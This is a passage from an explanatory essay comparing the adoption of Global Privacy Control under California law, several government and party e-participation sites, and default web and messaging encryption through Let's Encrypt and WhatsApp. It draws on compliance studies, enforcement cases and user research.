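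That law is the California Consumer Privacy Act, which lets residents opt out of the sale or "sharing" of their personal information. Sharing means passing it to other companies for advertising based on activity across different sites. The law covers businesses that earn at least $25 million a year, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or make half their revenue from selling such data. Under the state's regulations, a covered business must treat the signal as a valid opt-out request. Under a draft amendment, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), the signal also overrides any permission a user previously gave a particular site to sell her data, though the site may tell her about the conflict. Since January 2026, sites have also had to confirm that they honoured the signal, and *GPC Opt Out* (Grigsby, 2026) reports that many do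 so confusingly.

The California law avoided the argument over "tracking" by requiring less. A site may still record what visitors do on its own pages and pass the data to a "service provider" whose contract forbids selling it or using it for the provider's own business.

California has required compliance since January 2021, followed by Colorado in 2024, Connecticut and New Jersey in 2025, and Oregon in 2026, according to PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing. The best-known cases are all from California:

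| Date | Company | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora, cosmetics | $1.2 million |
| July 2025 | Healthline, health information | $1.55 million |
| September 2025 | Tractor Supply, farm and garden goods | $1.35 million |
| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million |
| March 2026 | PlayOn Sports, school sports tickets | $1.1 million |
| November 2026 | Polaris, off-road vehicles | $910,986 |
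| November 2026 | Hertz, car rental | $1.55 million |

The attorney general accused Sephora of ignoring GPC while letting other companies collect data about its shoppers in exchange for services. *SoK: Advances and Open Problems in Web Tracking* treats the settlement as establishing that ignoring GPC breaks the law. Because Sephora settled, no court ruled on a contested case, but other companies learned how the state would read the law. De La Torre (2026) reports in *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* that Polaris's "Decline All" button set off a Meta tracking pixel, an invisible image used to record visits. The joint investigation also led to Minnesota's first case under its own privacy law.

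These sums are small for companies the size of Disney or Hertz, and the accompanying orders may matter more. California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, requires Hertz to test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and phones (*Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*, 2026). In a separate decision, the agency ordered the clothing retailer Filson to stop all device-based sales and sharing of Californians' data with advertising technology companies until it can certify that it complies.

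### How many websites comply

More than 385,000 sites declared support for GPC in August 2026, according to W3C TAG, but researchers who test sites find much less compliance than such declarations suggest. For *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (2025), Hausladen, Wang and colleagues crawled 11,708 sites. Among those that appeared to sell or share data and kept a readable record of each visitor's choice, 44% recorded the opt-out correctly in December 2023 and 45% in April 2024.

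Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited 7,896 popular sites from California addresses in late 2025. They read the codes that sites use to tell advertisers whether a visitor has opted out, which come in an older and a newer format. With Global Privacy Control (GPC) on, 46.6% of sites using the older format recorded the opt-out, as did 47.2% of those using the newer one. Fewer than a fifth of the sites used either format, so the result may not hold for the rest.

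Even a correct record may not reach advertisers. In the baseline crawl, 82.7% of advertisers never received one of these codes from any site. Across GPC and the other opt-out methods Aziz and Wilson tried, most sites loaded fewer tracking pixels after an opt-out, but only 5% to 7% stopped loading them entirely. Some of the remaining pixels may be legal because they belong to companies with service-provider contracts, but outsiders can't see which companies have such contracts.

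Other tests found lower compliance, but their results need more caution. The auditing company webXray reported in March 2026 that 55% of sites still set advertising cookies after a GPC opt-out, according to TechRadar (2026), and that Google failed to honour the signal 86% of the time, according to PPC Land. But webXray sells its tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations, as Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out, and California law doesn't forbid setting a cookie. Compliance was also poor in phone apps. *Exercising the CCPA Opt-out Right on Android* tested 1,811 apps by sending GPC signals and blocking access to the phone's advertising identifier. The advertising network Vungle still had the user opted in for 338 apps and opted out for only 26.

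Timing causes some of the failures. Many sites leave opt-outs to their cookie-banner software, which may load after advertisers' code has started running. GPC arrives with the first request, so a site can act on it before loading any trackers, but only if someone has set the site up to do so. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed rules that would expressly name GPC and require businesses to honour it before deploying trackers that sell or share data. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

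California's Opt Me Out Act also requires browsers to offer an easy-to-use opt-out signal from 1 January 2027, but does not require them to switch it on. Chrome, Safari and Edge had no built-in GPC setting when the law passed in October 2025. The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) expects people across the country to benefit. GPC use is already substantial. Amazon received about 349.5 million advertising opt-out requests in 2025, most of them from visits with GPC already on, though one person can account for many visits.

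### Was it the law?

Do Not Track and GPC make an unusually close comparison because the signals are nearly identical and take equally little effort from users. Every major browser offered Do Not Track, yet it changed very little on websites. GPC grew from fewer than ten participating sites in February 2021 to hundreds of thousands five years later, without Chrome or Safari. Neither better engineering nor wider distribution plausibly explains GPC's greater adoption, so the legal duty to honor it is the leading explanation.

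Other things changed besides the legal duty to honor the signal. Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, the year the Cambridge Analytica scandal drew attention to how Facebook data could reach political campaigns. Apple and Mozilla began blocking trackers in their browsers, so advertisers had less tracking left to lose. California voters approved a specialist privacy agency in 2020, and researchers built software that can check thousands of sites. GPC also requires less than many advocates wanted from Do Not Track, and a narrower request might have gained wider acceptance in 2012 even without a law.

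Even three years after California made compliance compulsory, fewer than half of the measured sites complied. Among sites using the newer format for recording choices, the share honouring GPC rose from 15% in April 2024 to 47% in August 2025, although the two samples differed. By August 2025, regulators had announced only one of the six later penalties in the table, so fines probably weren't the main cause of the rise. The main cause may have been updates to the banner software that many sites share. The crawls ended in November 2025, before most of the fines, so they don't measure the effect of recent enforcement.

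*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) attributes the failure of both P3P and Do Not Track to missing enforcement. Co-author Zimmeck has a stake in GPC, but the P3P measurements support the argument. Sites faced a real penalty for sending no policy and almost none for sending a false one, and thousands posted whatever policy would get their cookies accepted.

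Researchers could separate the law's effect from that of the other changes by loading the same sites on the same day with Do Not Track, with GPC and with neither, from California and from a state without such a law. If sites responded only to GPC, and only in California, the legal duty would be the likely reason, because the year, the public mood and the sites would be the same. If they responded to GPC in both places, the result would be less conclusive, since some companies may find it simpler to apply California's rules to everyone.

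## The first online participation sites of governments and parties, 2001 to 2013

Like a Do Not Track signal, a comment on a government website achieves little unless the organisation receiving it acts. Few reformers worried about that around 2001. Taking part in politics had usually meant writing a letter or spending an evening at a meeting. The internet made it possible in minutes from home, and many people expected more participation as a result.

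A simple model shows when that should work. Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation* (2017), adapt a formula that political scientists devised to explain voting:

*R* = *P* × *B* − *C*.

Here *R* is a person's reward for taking part, *P* is the probability that it makes a difference, *B* is the benefit if it does, and *C* is the time and effort it takes. Suppose a resident values the repair of a street light at 10 and the effort of reporting the fault at 2. She reports it only if she puts the chance of a repair above 20%. A website that reduces the effort to 0.2 lowers that threshold to 2%, which should lead many more people to try it. But people revise *P* after each experience. If the resident concludes that the council ignores reports, she'll stop sending them, however easy the website is to use.

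### Estonia's Osale.ee

In 2001, the office of Estonia's prime minister, Mart Laar, started Today I Decide, a site where citizens could propose policies to the government. By 2008 it had more than 7,000 users and had received 1,187 ideas, but few users were active, many of the ideas were poor, and officials tended to send formal replies instead of discussing them. Supporters of online democracy were calling the site a failure within three years of its launch.

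The Government Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, opened a successor called Osale.ee in July 2007. Ministries would post draft laws there, usually for two to four weeks of comments, and then had 30 days to publish a reasoned answer. From 2008, citizens could also propose ideas, and a coordinator forwarded those that attracted votes or comments to the relevant ministry. For her master's thesis, *Understanding the Failure of E-Participation Projects*, Toots (2015) reconstructed the site's history from official documents and visitor statistics. She also interviewed the official who initiated the site, its first and then-current coordinators, an expert who had championed it and two former users, and drew on focus groups from a government evaluation.

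| Year | Average visits a week | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 279 | Launch in July |
| 2008 | 998 | Citizens' ideas added |
| 2009 | 1,372 | Online advertising campaign |
| 2010 | 933 | |
| 2011 | 564 (by the end of the year) | Coordinator leaves; rival government system opens |
| 2012 | 387 | |
| 2014 | 316 | |

The European Commission named Osale.ee a best practice in November 2009. Five years later, 13 of the site's 17 consultations that year received no comments, and the most popular received two. The government's evaluation found that the site's main supporters were five to ten active citizens.

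Toots traced most of the trouble to the institutions around the site. The site's aims were unclear because no regulation defined a "public consultation", and the officials involved still disagreed in 2015 about whether it had ever been meant for discussion. Some ministries already had their own ways of consulting people online. Officials also hesitated to discuss a law at an early stage, when comments could still change it, because they feared readers would take anything they wrote as official policy. Influential interest groups preferred to email the ministries directly.

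Osale.ee's first coordinator trained officials, reminded them to post each new draft and promoted the site to the public. She left in early 2011, and the work passed to two officials who spent about 5% of their time on it. Neither coordinator's job description mentioned the site, and no politician championed it. In April 2011, the government opened a separate system for circulating draft laws, which officials had to use. Posting on Osale.ee then became an extra task that reached few readers, so officials neglected the site, which gave readers even less reason to visit.

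The visitor numbers are consistent with this explanation. Visits also fell before 2011, but the 2010 figure is close to the 2008 one, so the earlier drop may just reflect the end of the advertising campaign. The end of the campaign doesn't explain the 40% fall in 2011. But the coordinator left and the rival system opened within months of each other, so their effects can't be separated using these numbers. Design problems may also have contributed, because nobody had improved the software since 2008 and it worked badly on phones.

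In a 2011 study, Andrew Chadwick had also examined the institution behind a failed online engagement project, in an American county he called TechCounty. He found that the causes of the failure included unstable budgets, ambivalence among politicians and staff, and worry about legal risks.

A lack of public interest in politics is a less convincing explanation for the low use of Osale.ee. After a party-funding scandal in 2012, political parties, academics and civic groups set up a site called the People's Assembly to collect ideas for reform. It was open for three weeks in January 2013 and drew 60,000 visitors and about 6,000 proposals and comments. Fifteen proposals went to parliament, and one result was a 2014 law letting citizens petition parliament with 1,000 signatures. The scandal gave the Assembly more publicity than a routine consultation would get, but people also knew that the parties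 were waiting for the results.

A legal duty seems to have made the difference for Global Privacy Control, but the Estonian case also suggests that such a duty may not be enough. Estonian law already required officials to answer citizens' questions within 30 days, yet some proposals on Osale.ee got no reply. Taiwan later required replies to online petitions. But a formal reply can satisfy this kind of duty without anyone considering the idea.

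### The Obama White House

Barack Obama promised in 2008 to use technology to open up government, and his White House launched two participation sites. Micah Sifry, who was then editing a news site about technology and politics, describes their history in an essay in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025).

The first, Open for Questions, let people submit questions about the economy and vote on which ones President Obama should answer. In March 2009, it gathered more than 100,000 questions and 3.6 million votes within days. Several of the most popular questions were about legalising and taxing marijuana, which 35% to 45% of Americans supported. Obama joked about what this said "about the online audience", answered no, and moved on. The press treated the result as a prank by organised campaigners. Obama hardly took part in later rounds, participation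 declined, and the White House quietly dropped the voting.

We the People, launched in September 2011, promised an official response to any petition that gathered 5,000 signatures in 30 days. People started more than 7,800 petitions in the first week. Staff couldn't keep up, so the White House raised the bar, twice:

| Signatures required | From | Share of petitions that reached it |
|---|---|---|
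| 5,000 | September 2011 | 44% |
| 25,000 | October 2011 | 9% |
| 100,000 | January 2013 | 2% |

By July 2016, the White House had answered 227 of the 268 petitions that qualified, or 85%, so it mostly kept its literal promise to respond. But the average wait for an answer to petitions from 2013 was 271 days. Critics complained that the White House avoided awkward subjects, such as a pardon for the whistleblower Edward Snowden. Only two petitions had notable consequences. One preceded a law allowing people to unlock their mobile phones, and the other prompted Obama to support state bans on conversion therapy for minors. In April 2014, people created just 85 petitions, half of which had fewer than 500 signatures.

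Sifry concludes that giving citizens more voice without more power is futile, and that both sites failed because they had no strong sponsor inside the White House and no organised movement outside it. The figures fit that view, but part of the decline was probably fading novelty. One early success was a petition to build the Death Star from *Star Wars*, which officials declined, saying it would cost $850 quadrillion. The higher thresholds also show that easy participation shifts work to whoever has to reply. A petition took minutes to write, but a serious answer took staff time that the site did not provide.

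### LiquidFeedback and the German Pirate Party

Germany's Pirate Party, founded in 2006, seemed a much more promising place for online participation. Its members were keen on technology, the party was growing too fast for everyone to meet in one hall, and it had wanted online decision-making almost from the start. In August 2010, it launched a national installation of LiquidFeedback, software for what supporters call liquid democracy.

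Each member could vote on a proposal directly or delegate the vote to another member, who could delegate it again. If Anna delegated to Ben and Ben delegated to Carla, Carla would cast three votes. Anna could delegate her vote on all issues, on one subject such as the environment, or on a single issue, and she could take it back at any time. Members could also write competing proposals, which needed a minimum level of support before going to a vote.

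*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed the system's complete records from August 2010 to November 2013, which cover 13,836 users, 6,517 proposals and almost half a million votes. Members could use pseudonyms, so the records show how much people participated but not what sort of people they were. Participation was very uneven. About a quarter of users voted more than ten times, 8% voted more than 100 times, and 54 people voted more than 1,000 times.

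Delegation concentrated power further. Most people received no delegations, while 38 received more than 100 at some point, and critics in the party called the influence of these "super-voters" undemocratic. When Kling and colleagues recounted the votes without delegations, 84.9% of the results stayed the same. Super-voters usually sided with the majority, and when they could have reversed a result, they did so only about a third of the time.

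That is reassuring about how they behaved, but *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) points out that a more even distribution of power may be desirable even if the powerful behave responsibly. A recount also assumes that everyone who delegated would otherwise not have voted. Many might have voted themselves, and not necessarily as their delegates did. Before delegating, members had agreed with their future delegates on 61% of votes, compared with 51% for two random users.

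The system did influence the party at first. *5 years of Liquid Democracy in Germany* (Swierczek, 2011) reports that more than 3,000 members registered in time for the next conference, which adopted 28 proposals prepared in LiquidFeedback. But the results were only recommendations. Swierczek, one of the software's four developers, attributes this to a conflict between privacy and verification. Many members wanted pseudonyms so that their political opinions couldn't be linked to them later. But without names, members couldn't check that each vote came from a real member, and the developers thought it unsafe to base binding decisions on votes nobody could check.

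In *Is Liquid Democracy Compatible with Representative Democracy?*, Deseriis (2022) puts more weight on power within the party. In twelve interviews with developers, elected representatives and prominent delegates, he found a wider loss of trust between the system's supporters and opponents. The party's board also resisted a plan to turn LiquidFeedback into a permanent conference that could make binding decisions, which would have competed with the board. According to Deseriis, the four developers had already left the party in January 2011, frustrated by the deadlock.

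Use of LiquidFeedback grew after the Pirate Party won 8.9% of the vote in Berlin in 2011, then dropped after a party conference later that year, as members argued over super-voters and the system's future. The party had asked for the tool and people were willing to use it, so its history is evidence that enthusiasm for a tool can't replace agreement about how its results should be used.

### FixMyStreet, where the council could simply do the job

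The British charity mySociety launched FixMyStreet in February 2007, five months before Osale.ee. FixMyStreet cost £6,660 to develop. A resident marks a pothole, broken street light or graffiti on a map and describes the problem, and the site sends the report to the right council. Anyone can later mark the problem as fixed, and the site emails the person who reported it. The number of reports per year rose steadily, reaching 106,601 in 2013.

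The site avoided several of the obstacles that stopped the others. It was useful even to a lone user, because a single report could get a pothole filled. Councils already had repair crews and a complaints procedure, and the site delivered reports straight into their existing systems or inboxes. The purpose of a report was clear, and few people oppose fixing potholes. Those advantages don't carry over easily to a site about legislation, where citizens may want opposing outcomes.

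Sjoberg and colleagues used the site's records of 399,364 reports by 154,957 people to test whether a successful first report leads people to report again. The typical user sent one report, while the most active sent 2,108. Users, councils or neighbours had marked about 40% of the problems as fixed.

In the raw data, 24.1% of people whose first problem was fixed sent another report, compared with 13.6% of the rest. That comparison is misleading, because users recorded most of the fixes themselves, and someone who returns to the site to do so is probably keener to begin with. The second report might also have come before the repair. The researchers therefore made three changes:

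1. They dropped everyone who had marked their own first problem as fixed, leaving only fixes recorded by the council or another user.
2. They counted only fixes recorded within 35 days of the first report, and only further reports sent between day 35 and the end of the year.
3. They adjusted for the council, the date, the type of problem and whether the user had attached a photo, which they took as a sign of commitment.

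Among the remaining 78,626 people, the model predicts that 11.6% would report again if nobody had marked the first problem as fixed, and 18.2% if somebody had. That is an increase of 6.6 percentage points, or 57%.

Several checks support reading this as cause and effect. The fix always came before the second report. The gap stayed at around six points for any cut-off from 15 to 60 days, and the link held in each year analysed separately. The estimate also barely changed when the researchers adjusted for 187 detailed categories of problem, which they did because some people report trivial problems that are both common and easy to fix.

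The study is still not an experiment. People who write clear, polite reports may get faster repairs and also be more likely to report again, and whether a report includes a photo is only a crude measure of its quality. The records show only whether somebody marked a problem as fixed, not whether it was actually fixed. The email announcing the repair may also prompt people to report again by reminding them that the site exists.

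The first change also introduces a bias. A keen user whose street light works again will often record the repair, which removes her from the study. If a neighbour records it first, she has no need to and stays in. The "fixed" group therefore keeps keen users that the "unfixed" group loses, which would exaggerate the effect of a response. Sjoberg and colleagues call their estimate conservative because the unfixed group includes people whose problems were fixed after day 35. Including those people would lower the estimate, but perhaps not by enough to cancel out the exaggeration. A response probably does encourage people to return, but the increase could be well below 57%.

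Even at face value, more than four in five people whose first report was successful didn't send another within the year. Some may have had nothing else to report. FixMyStreet kept growing mainly because new people kept arriving, and each could get something from a single visit.

### What builders say about their own failures

Most failed tools leave no such records, so researchers often ask the people who built them. TechSoup Europe's *Civic tech tools that did not meet expectations* draws on six interviews about tools in Central and Eastern Europe, the Balkans and Russia. The builders blamed people and organisations more often than technology. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, the group Zašto ne? built a site for reporting problems in schools, but no student council or university would take it over. In Ukraine, two organisations built the same kind of tool for tracking party finances and launched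 their versions a month apart. Several builders complained that grants paid for launching tools on schedule but not for improving them afterwards.

*Ten Years of Failed Civic Tech in Germany* (Rehak, 2023), written for a workshop on discontinued civic technology, reports a similar pattern in four volunteer projects that opened up council records, parliamentary questions and building plans. Three of the four had closed, and a few volunteers were barely keeping the fourth going. Some councils had wanted to adopt the services but lacked the staff and procedures, and stable funding was scarce. Rehak argues that hackathons, events where volunteers build software in a day or two, add prototypes to a field that already has plenty.

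Founders know things that visitor logs don't record, such as who stopped answering their emails. But they are poorly placed to explain why strangers stayed away, and blaming a donor or a ministry is more comfortable than blaming their own idea. These studies also cover only disappointing projects, so they can't show whether successful tools faced equally rigid grants and reluctant officials.

Alexey Sidorenko of Teplitsa, a Russian group that builds tools for charities, told TechSoup Europe that its first website builder was too complicated, and only three organisations used it. Teplitsa then released a simpler one, and more than 50 organisations set up sites within months. His explanation deserves more trust because he was admitting his own group's failure and the second builder offers a comparison. It is much less clear why a site for reporting corruption, built by Transparency International's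 Lithuanian branch, received only a handful of reports. A former staff member offered two explanations: people had other places to report corruption, and the site never made clear what would happen after they reported it. A clear promise to follow up would help only if the second explanation were true, and finding out would mean asking people who had seen corruption but never used the site.

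## Encryption switched on by default, 2013 to 2026

Web encryption and encrypted messaging were far more successful than Estonia's consultation site, which needed officials and citizens to change their habits at the same time. The encryption tools needed almost nothing from the public, and few of their users made any decision about encryption. Between 2015 and 2020, the share of page loads in Google's Chrome browser that used encrypted connections rose from less than half to at least 95%. In 2016, about a billion WhatsApp users got end-to-end encryption through an app update.

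HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, hides data from anyone between a browser and a website, but the website can still read it. WhatsApp's encryption hides messages even from the company that carries them.

### What the Snowden disclosures changed

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for America's National Security Agency, had copied. The documents showed that the agency and its British counterpart were collecting ordinary internet traffic on an enormous scale. That October, the Washington Post reported that the two agencies were copying data as it moved between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's.

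Many companies had used encryption mainly for passwords and card numbers. They now had a commercial reason to encrypt everything else, because foreign customers might avoid services whose data American spies could read. Engineers' attitudes changed too. In May 2014, the Internet Engineering Task Force declared that mass monitoring was an attack and that protocol designers should try to prevent it.

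It is harder to say how much encryption the disclosures caused. A study abstract quoted in *Let's Encrypt Is Making Web Encryption Easier* (Schneier) attributes the industry's wide use of encryption to a wish to resist mass surveillance, but assumes this without testing it. The dates suggest that the disclosures played a smaller role. According to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues), two groups, one at Mozilla and one at the University of Michigan and EFF, were each working on automatic certificates in 2012. They began working together in May 2013, a month before the first Snowden story. The app that became Signal dates from 2010.

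The disclosures probably helped Let's Encrypt and Signal find partners, though they did not start either project. Let's Encrypt secured its first funding commitments in late 2014, and WhatsApp began adding Signal's encryption the same year.

### What a certificate is and what it used to cost

Encryption offers little protection to someone connected to an impostor. Without certificates, someone controlling a café's Wi-Fi could pose as a bank's website and set up an encrypted connection between the visitor and himself. A certificate is a statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name, such as example.com. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls the name, signs it. Browsers and operating systems carry a list of the authorities they trust, and the browser checks each site's certificate against that list, as Increment explains. This happens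 automatically, whereas PGP users had to check one another's keys themselves.

The website's owner did all the work and paid for it. In 2015, a one-year certificate for a single domain cost an average of $178 from the five largest authorities that charged. A wildcard certificate, which also covers names such as shop.example.com, averaged $766. One authority, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged to cancel them, which became a problem in 2014 when a software flaw called Heartbleed forced many sites to replace their keys.

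The owner also had to generate a key, submit a request, prove control of the domain, wait for the certificate (sometimes for days) and configure the server with obscure commands. Installation alone often took more than an hour, and the owner had to repeat the process every year or so. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates were correctly configured, and owners let about 20% lapse before renewing them. A small business with an online menu had little reason to do all this, because most of the benefit went to its visitors.

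### How Let's Encrypt issues a certificate

Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015 as a free certificate authority with no human involvement in issuing certificates. A program on the website's server talks to the authority's computers using a protocol called ACME. In the most common version, it works like this:

1. **Register.** The server's program creates a key pair and sends the public key to Let's Encrypt, which uses it to recognise later messages from the same account.
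2. **Order.** The program lists the domain names it wants the certificate to cover.
3. **Receive a challenge.** Let's Encrypt sends back a random value for each name.
4. **Answer it.** The program puts a file containing that value at an agreed address on the website.
5. **Check.** Let's Encrypt visits the address. If the right file is there, whoever sent the request evidently controls the site.
6. **Issue.** The program sends the public key that the website will use, and Let's Encrypt signs a certificate for it.

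The program renews a certificate by ordering another one. The certificates last only 90 days, partly to push owners to automate renewal, since few people want to do it by hand four times a year. This seems to work, as 2.2% of the popular sites using Let's Encrypt had expired certificates in January 2019, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites.

Aas and colleagues argue that the low price and the automation depended on each other. An authority can't give away millions of certificates if its staff must check each one, and requiring a payment for each certificate would make it hard for a hosting company to automate them for all its customers.

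Let's Encrypt also had to get browsers to accept its signatures. A new authority could apply to join browsers' lists of trusted authorities, but older phones and computers might not receive the updated lists for years. In October 2014, an established authority, IdenTrust, agreed to vouch for Let's Encrypt's certificates, so they worked in nearly every browser from the first day. A rival system, DANE, published in 2012, required browsers and websites to change together. It faced the same chicken-and-egg problem that Mozilla had identified with Do Not Track, and no major browser and almost no websites adopted it.

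Many website owners got encryption without choosing it. By 2019, about 200 hosting companies had built Let's Encrypt into their services, and some switched it on for every customer. A plug-in for cPanel, a program that hosting companies use to manage websites, accounted for about half of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates.

### How much of the web is encrypted

Browser makers measure the share of page loads that use HTTPS. Chrome's figures vary by operating system, hence the ranges below.

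| Year | Chrome | Firefox, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30–45% | 39% (start of 2016) |
| 2019 | 72–95% | over 80% |
| About 2020 | 95–99% | |
| 2022 | | 82% |
| 2025 | 84% on Linux, 95% on Windows | about 80% |

The Chrome figures come from Aas and colleagues and from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). The Firefox figures come from Willison (2025) and Tech Newsday's *Let's Encrypt issues three billionth certificate*, except the 2019 figure, which comes from ISRG (2019), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt. ISRG doesn't name a browser, but its figures start from the same 39%.

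Both browsers show a steep rise and then a plateau. Chrome's plateau is higher, and the published figures don't show why, though the two browsers' users may differ in where they live and which sites they visit. The choice of figure can make the rise look larger. ISRG's *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) compares the original 39% with "over 95%" in many parts of the world today. If the 39% is Firefox's worldwide average, the matching figure for 2025 is about 80%.

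TechnologyChecker's more recent *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 98.6% of requests by people used HTTPS. This figure is not directly comparable with the share of page loads, because one page load can produce dozens of requests.

Much of what remains unencrypted in Chrome is on private networks, such as the settings page of a home router. A certificate authority can't issue a normal certificate for the address 192.168.0.1, because millions of devices share it. Excluding private sites, Chrome's 2025 figure rises to nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac.

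### Which push made the difference?

Let's Encrypt arrived amid several other efforts to get websites to encrypt. In August 2014, Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results. Over the next two years, browser makers limited some features to encrypted sites, including a faster version of the web's protocol and, in Chrome, access to a visitor's location. In January 2017, Chrome started labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

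Aas and colleagues tracked about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019, which helps to narrow down the causes:

| Date | Sites without HTTPS | Sites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 62,142 (44%) | Not yet open |
| January 2016 | 56,280 (40%) | 330 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 (34%) | 8,199 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 (21%) | 18,326 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 (14%) | 30,229 |

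About a year after Google began ranking HTTPS sites higher, 44% of these sites still had no HTTPS, so better rankings were evidently not enough. Chrome's July 2018 label cannot explain most of the change either, because about three quarters of the fall in the share without HTTPS came before January 2018. Some owners may, however, have been responding to Chrome's earlier label or anticipating the July 2018 one.

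Let's Encrypt doesn't explain all of the growth in HTTPS either. The number of sites without HTTPS fell by nearly 6,000 before January 2016, when only 330 sites used Let's Encrypt. Of the long-popular sites that later used it, 75% had switched from another certificate authority, so they had used HTTPS before.

Let's Encrypt's direct contribution to page loads was even smaller. In early 2019, its certificates secured only 3.6% of new encrypted connections made by Firefox beta users. Most traffic goes to a few very large sites, which could easily afford certificates and had their own reasons to encrypt. A later comparison by Unmitigated Risk found that Let's Encrypt issued 46.1% of all certificates but ranked third by actual use in Firefox.

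Let's Encrypt's role looks much larger when measured by websites instead of visits. Most of the sites that adopted it were new to HTTPS, and by January 2026 it served 60.7% of all websites, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026). Many of these sites would probably have stayed unencrypted if their owners had needed to pay $178 and spend an afternoon to get a certificate.

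The efforts also reinforced one another, so their effects can't be fully separated. Google could hardly have labelled every unencrypted site "Not secure" if certificates had still been expensive and hard to install. And site owners who were indifferent to encryption had little reason to install even a free certificate until visitors could see a warning.

The last few per cent seem to need still more pressure. Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025) reports that in 2021 Chrome began trying HTTPS first for addresses typed into its address bar, and in 2022 it offered an optional warning before insecure connections. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads and found that, for many, switching to HTTPS wasn't especially hard but "simply has not received attention".

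In October 2026, Chrome began warning users by default before connecting to public sites without encryption (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). The older label appeared only after the browser had connected and the user's data was already exposed, and many people didn't notice it. In an earlier trial of the new default, the median user saw less than one warning a week. If half of all page loads were still unencrypted, as in 2015, people would see warnings constantly and soon learn to ignore them.

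### How a billion people got the Signal protocol

The Signal protocol is a method of end-to-end encryption that the makers of the Signal app developed and let other companies use. It automates almost everything that PGP's users struggled to do in laboratory tests. When someone installs the app, her phone creates her keys and uploads the public ones to the company's server. When a friend writes to her, his phone fetches her public keys and encrypts the message, even if her phone is off. The two phones then keep changing the keys and deleting the old ones, so a thief who steals today's keys can't decrypt messages he intercepted last month.

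WhatsApp started adding the protocol in 2014 and finished in April 2016. *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools* (Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues) reports that the update reached about a billion users and barely changed how the app worked. The network effect that had blocked encrypted email now helped encryption spread, because anyone who joined WhatsApp to reach their family also got encryption.

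WhatsApp also had less to lose from encryption than most companies because it didn't need to read messages to make money. It sold no advertising and had charged some users about a dollar a year. Its co-founder Jan Koum, who grew up in the Soviet Union, described private communication as a personal cause. Facebook, which bought WhatsApp in 2014, allowed the change but didn't make encryption the default in its own Messenger until December 2023. In May 2026, Apple and Google brought end-to-end encryption to RCS, the successor to text messages, for chats between iPhones and Android phones (Klosowski, 2026, *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*).

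When keys are handled automatically, the phone relies on the company's server to supply the right one, so a dishonest company could send its own key and read the messages. Two users can detect this by comparing a code on their phones, but they have to know that the code exists and what it is for.

### Why people hadn't switched by themselves

Most people hadn't moved to encrypted messaging apps, even though fairly easy ones already existed. Abu-Salma and colleagues interviewed 60 people in Britain about the apps they used and why they had adopted or dropped them. The researchers looked for ordinary users rather than activists or journalists. The first ten interviews were open-ended and averaged 35 minutes, while the other 50 followed a script and averaged 90 minutes. Participants also ranked their apps by security and could draw how they thought messages travelled.

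The main obstacle was that people needed to use the same apps as their contacts. Fifty of the 60 said they mostly used the apps that most of their contacts used. Two had tried Pidgin, a chat program with an encryption add-on, but gave it up because too few of their contacts used it. Many iPhone owners used WhatsApp even with other iPhone owners. They thought Apple's iMessage was more secure, but it didn't reach everyone they knew and they didn't want to manage two apps.

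Participants had some trouble using the apps, but this was rarely the main reason they stopped. That doesn't contradict the PGP experiments, since these apps were much easier to use. But even a small extra step could put people off. Telegram encrypts messages end to end only in an optional "Secret Chat" mode, which didn't work for groups. Telegram users in the study generally didn't switch to it for individual chats, because it was a nuisance or they forgot.

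Most participants also thought secure apps were pointless. All but two believed no app could protect them from a technically skilled attacker, and 57 couldn't correctly explain how end-to-end encryption differs from encryption that the company can undo. All but seven thought ordinary mobile phone calls were the safest way to communicate and instant messages the least safe, although WhatsApp's messages were far better protected than those calls. People who believe governments can read everything have little reason to change apps, so the Snowden disclosures may have discouraged some users even though they motivated engineers.

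The interviews are good evidence of how people think about messaging, but not of how common each view is. Two thirds of the participants were students, and the researchers recruited mainly through a university and organisations such as banks and hospitals. People can also be wrong about why they use an app. Still, the findings fit what happened when a billion people, who mostly wouldn't have moved to a secure app, got encryption in the app they already had.

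The researchers advised security engineers to do more of this instead of building new apps. A follow-up, *Exploring User Mental Models of End-to-End Encrypted Communication Tools* (Abu-Salma, Redmiles and colleagues, 2018), suggested that the main problem might have shifted from getting people to adopt encrypted apps to keeping those who already had them from sending sensitive information through less secure channels.

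### What the encryption leaves exposed

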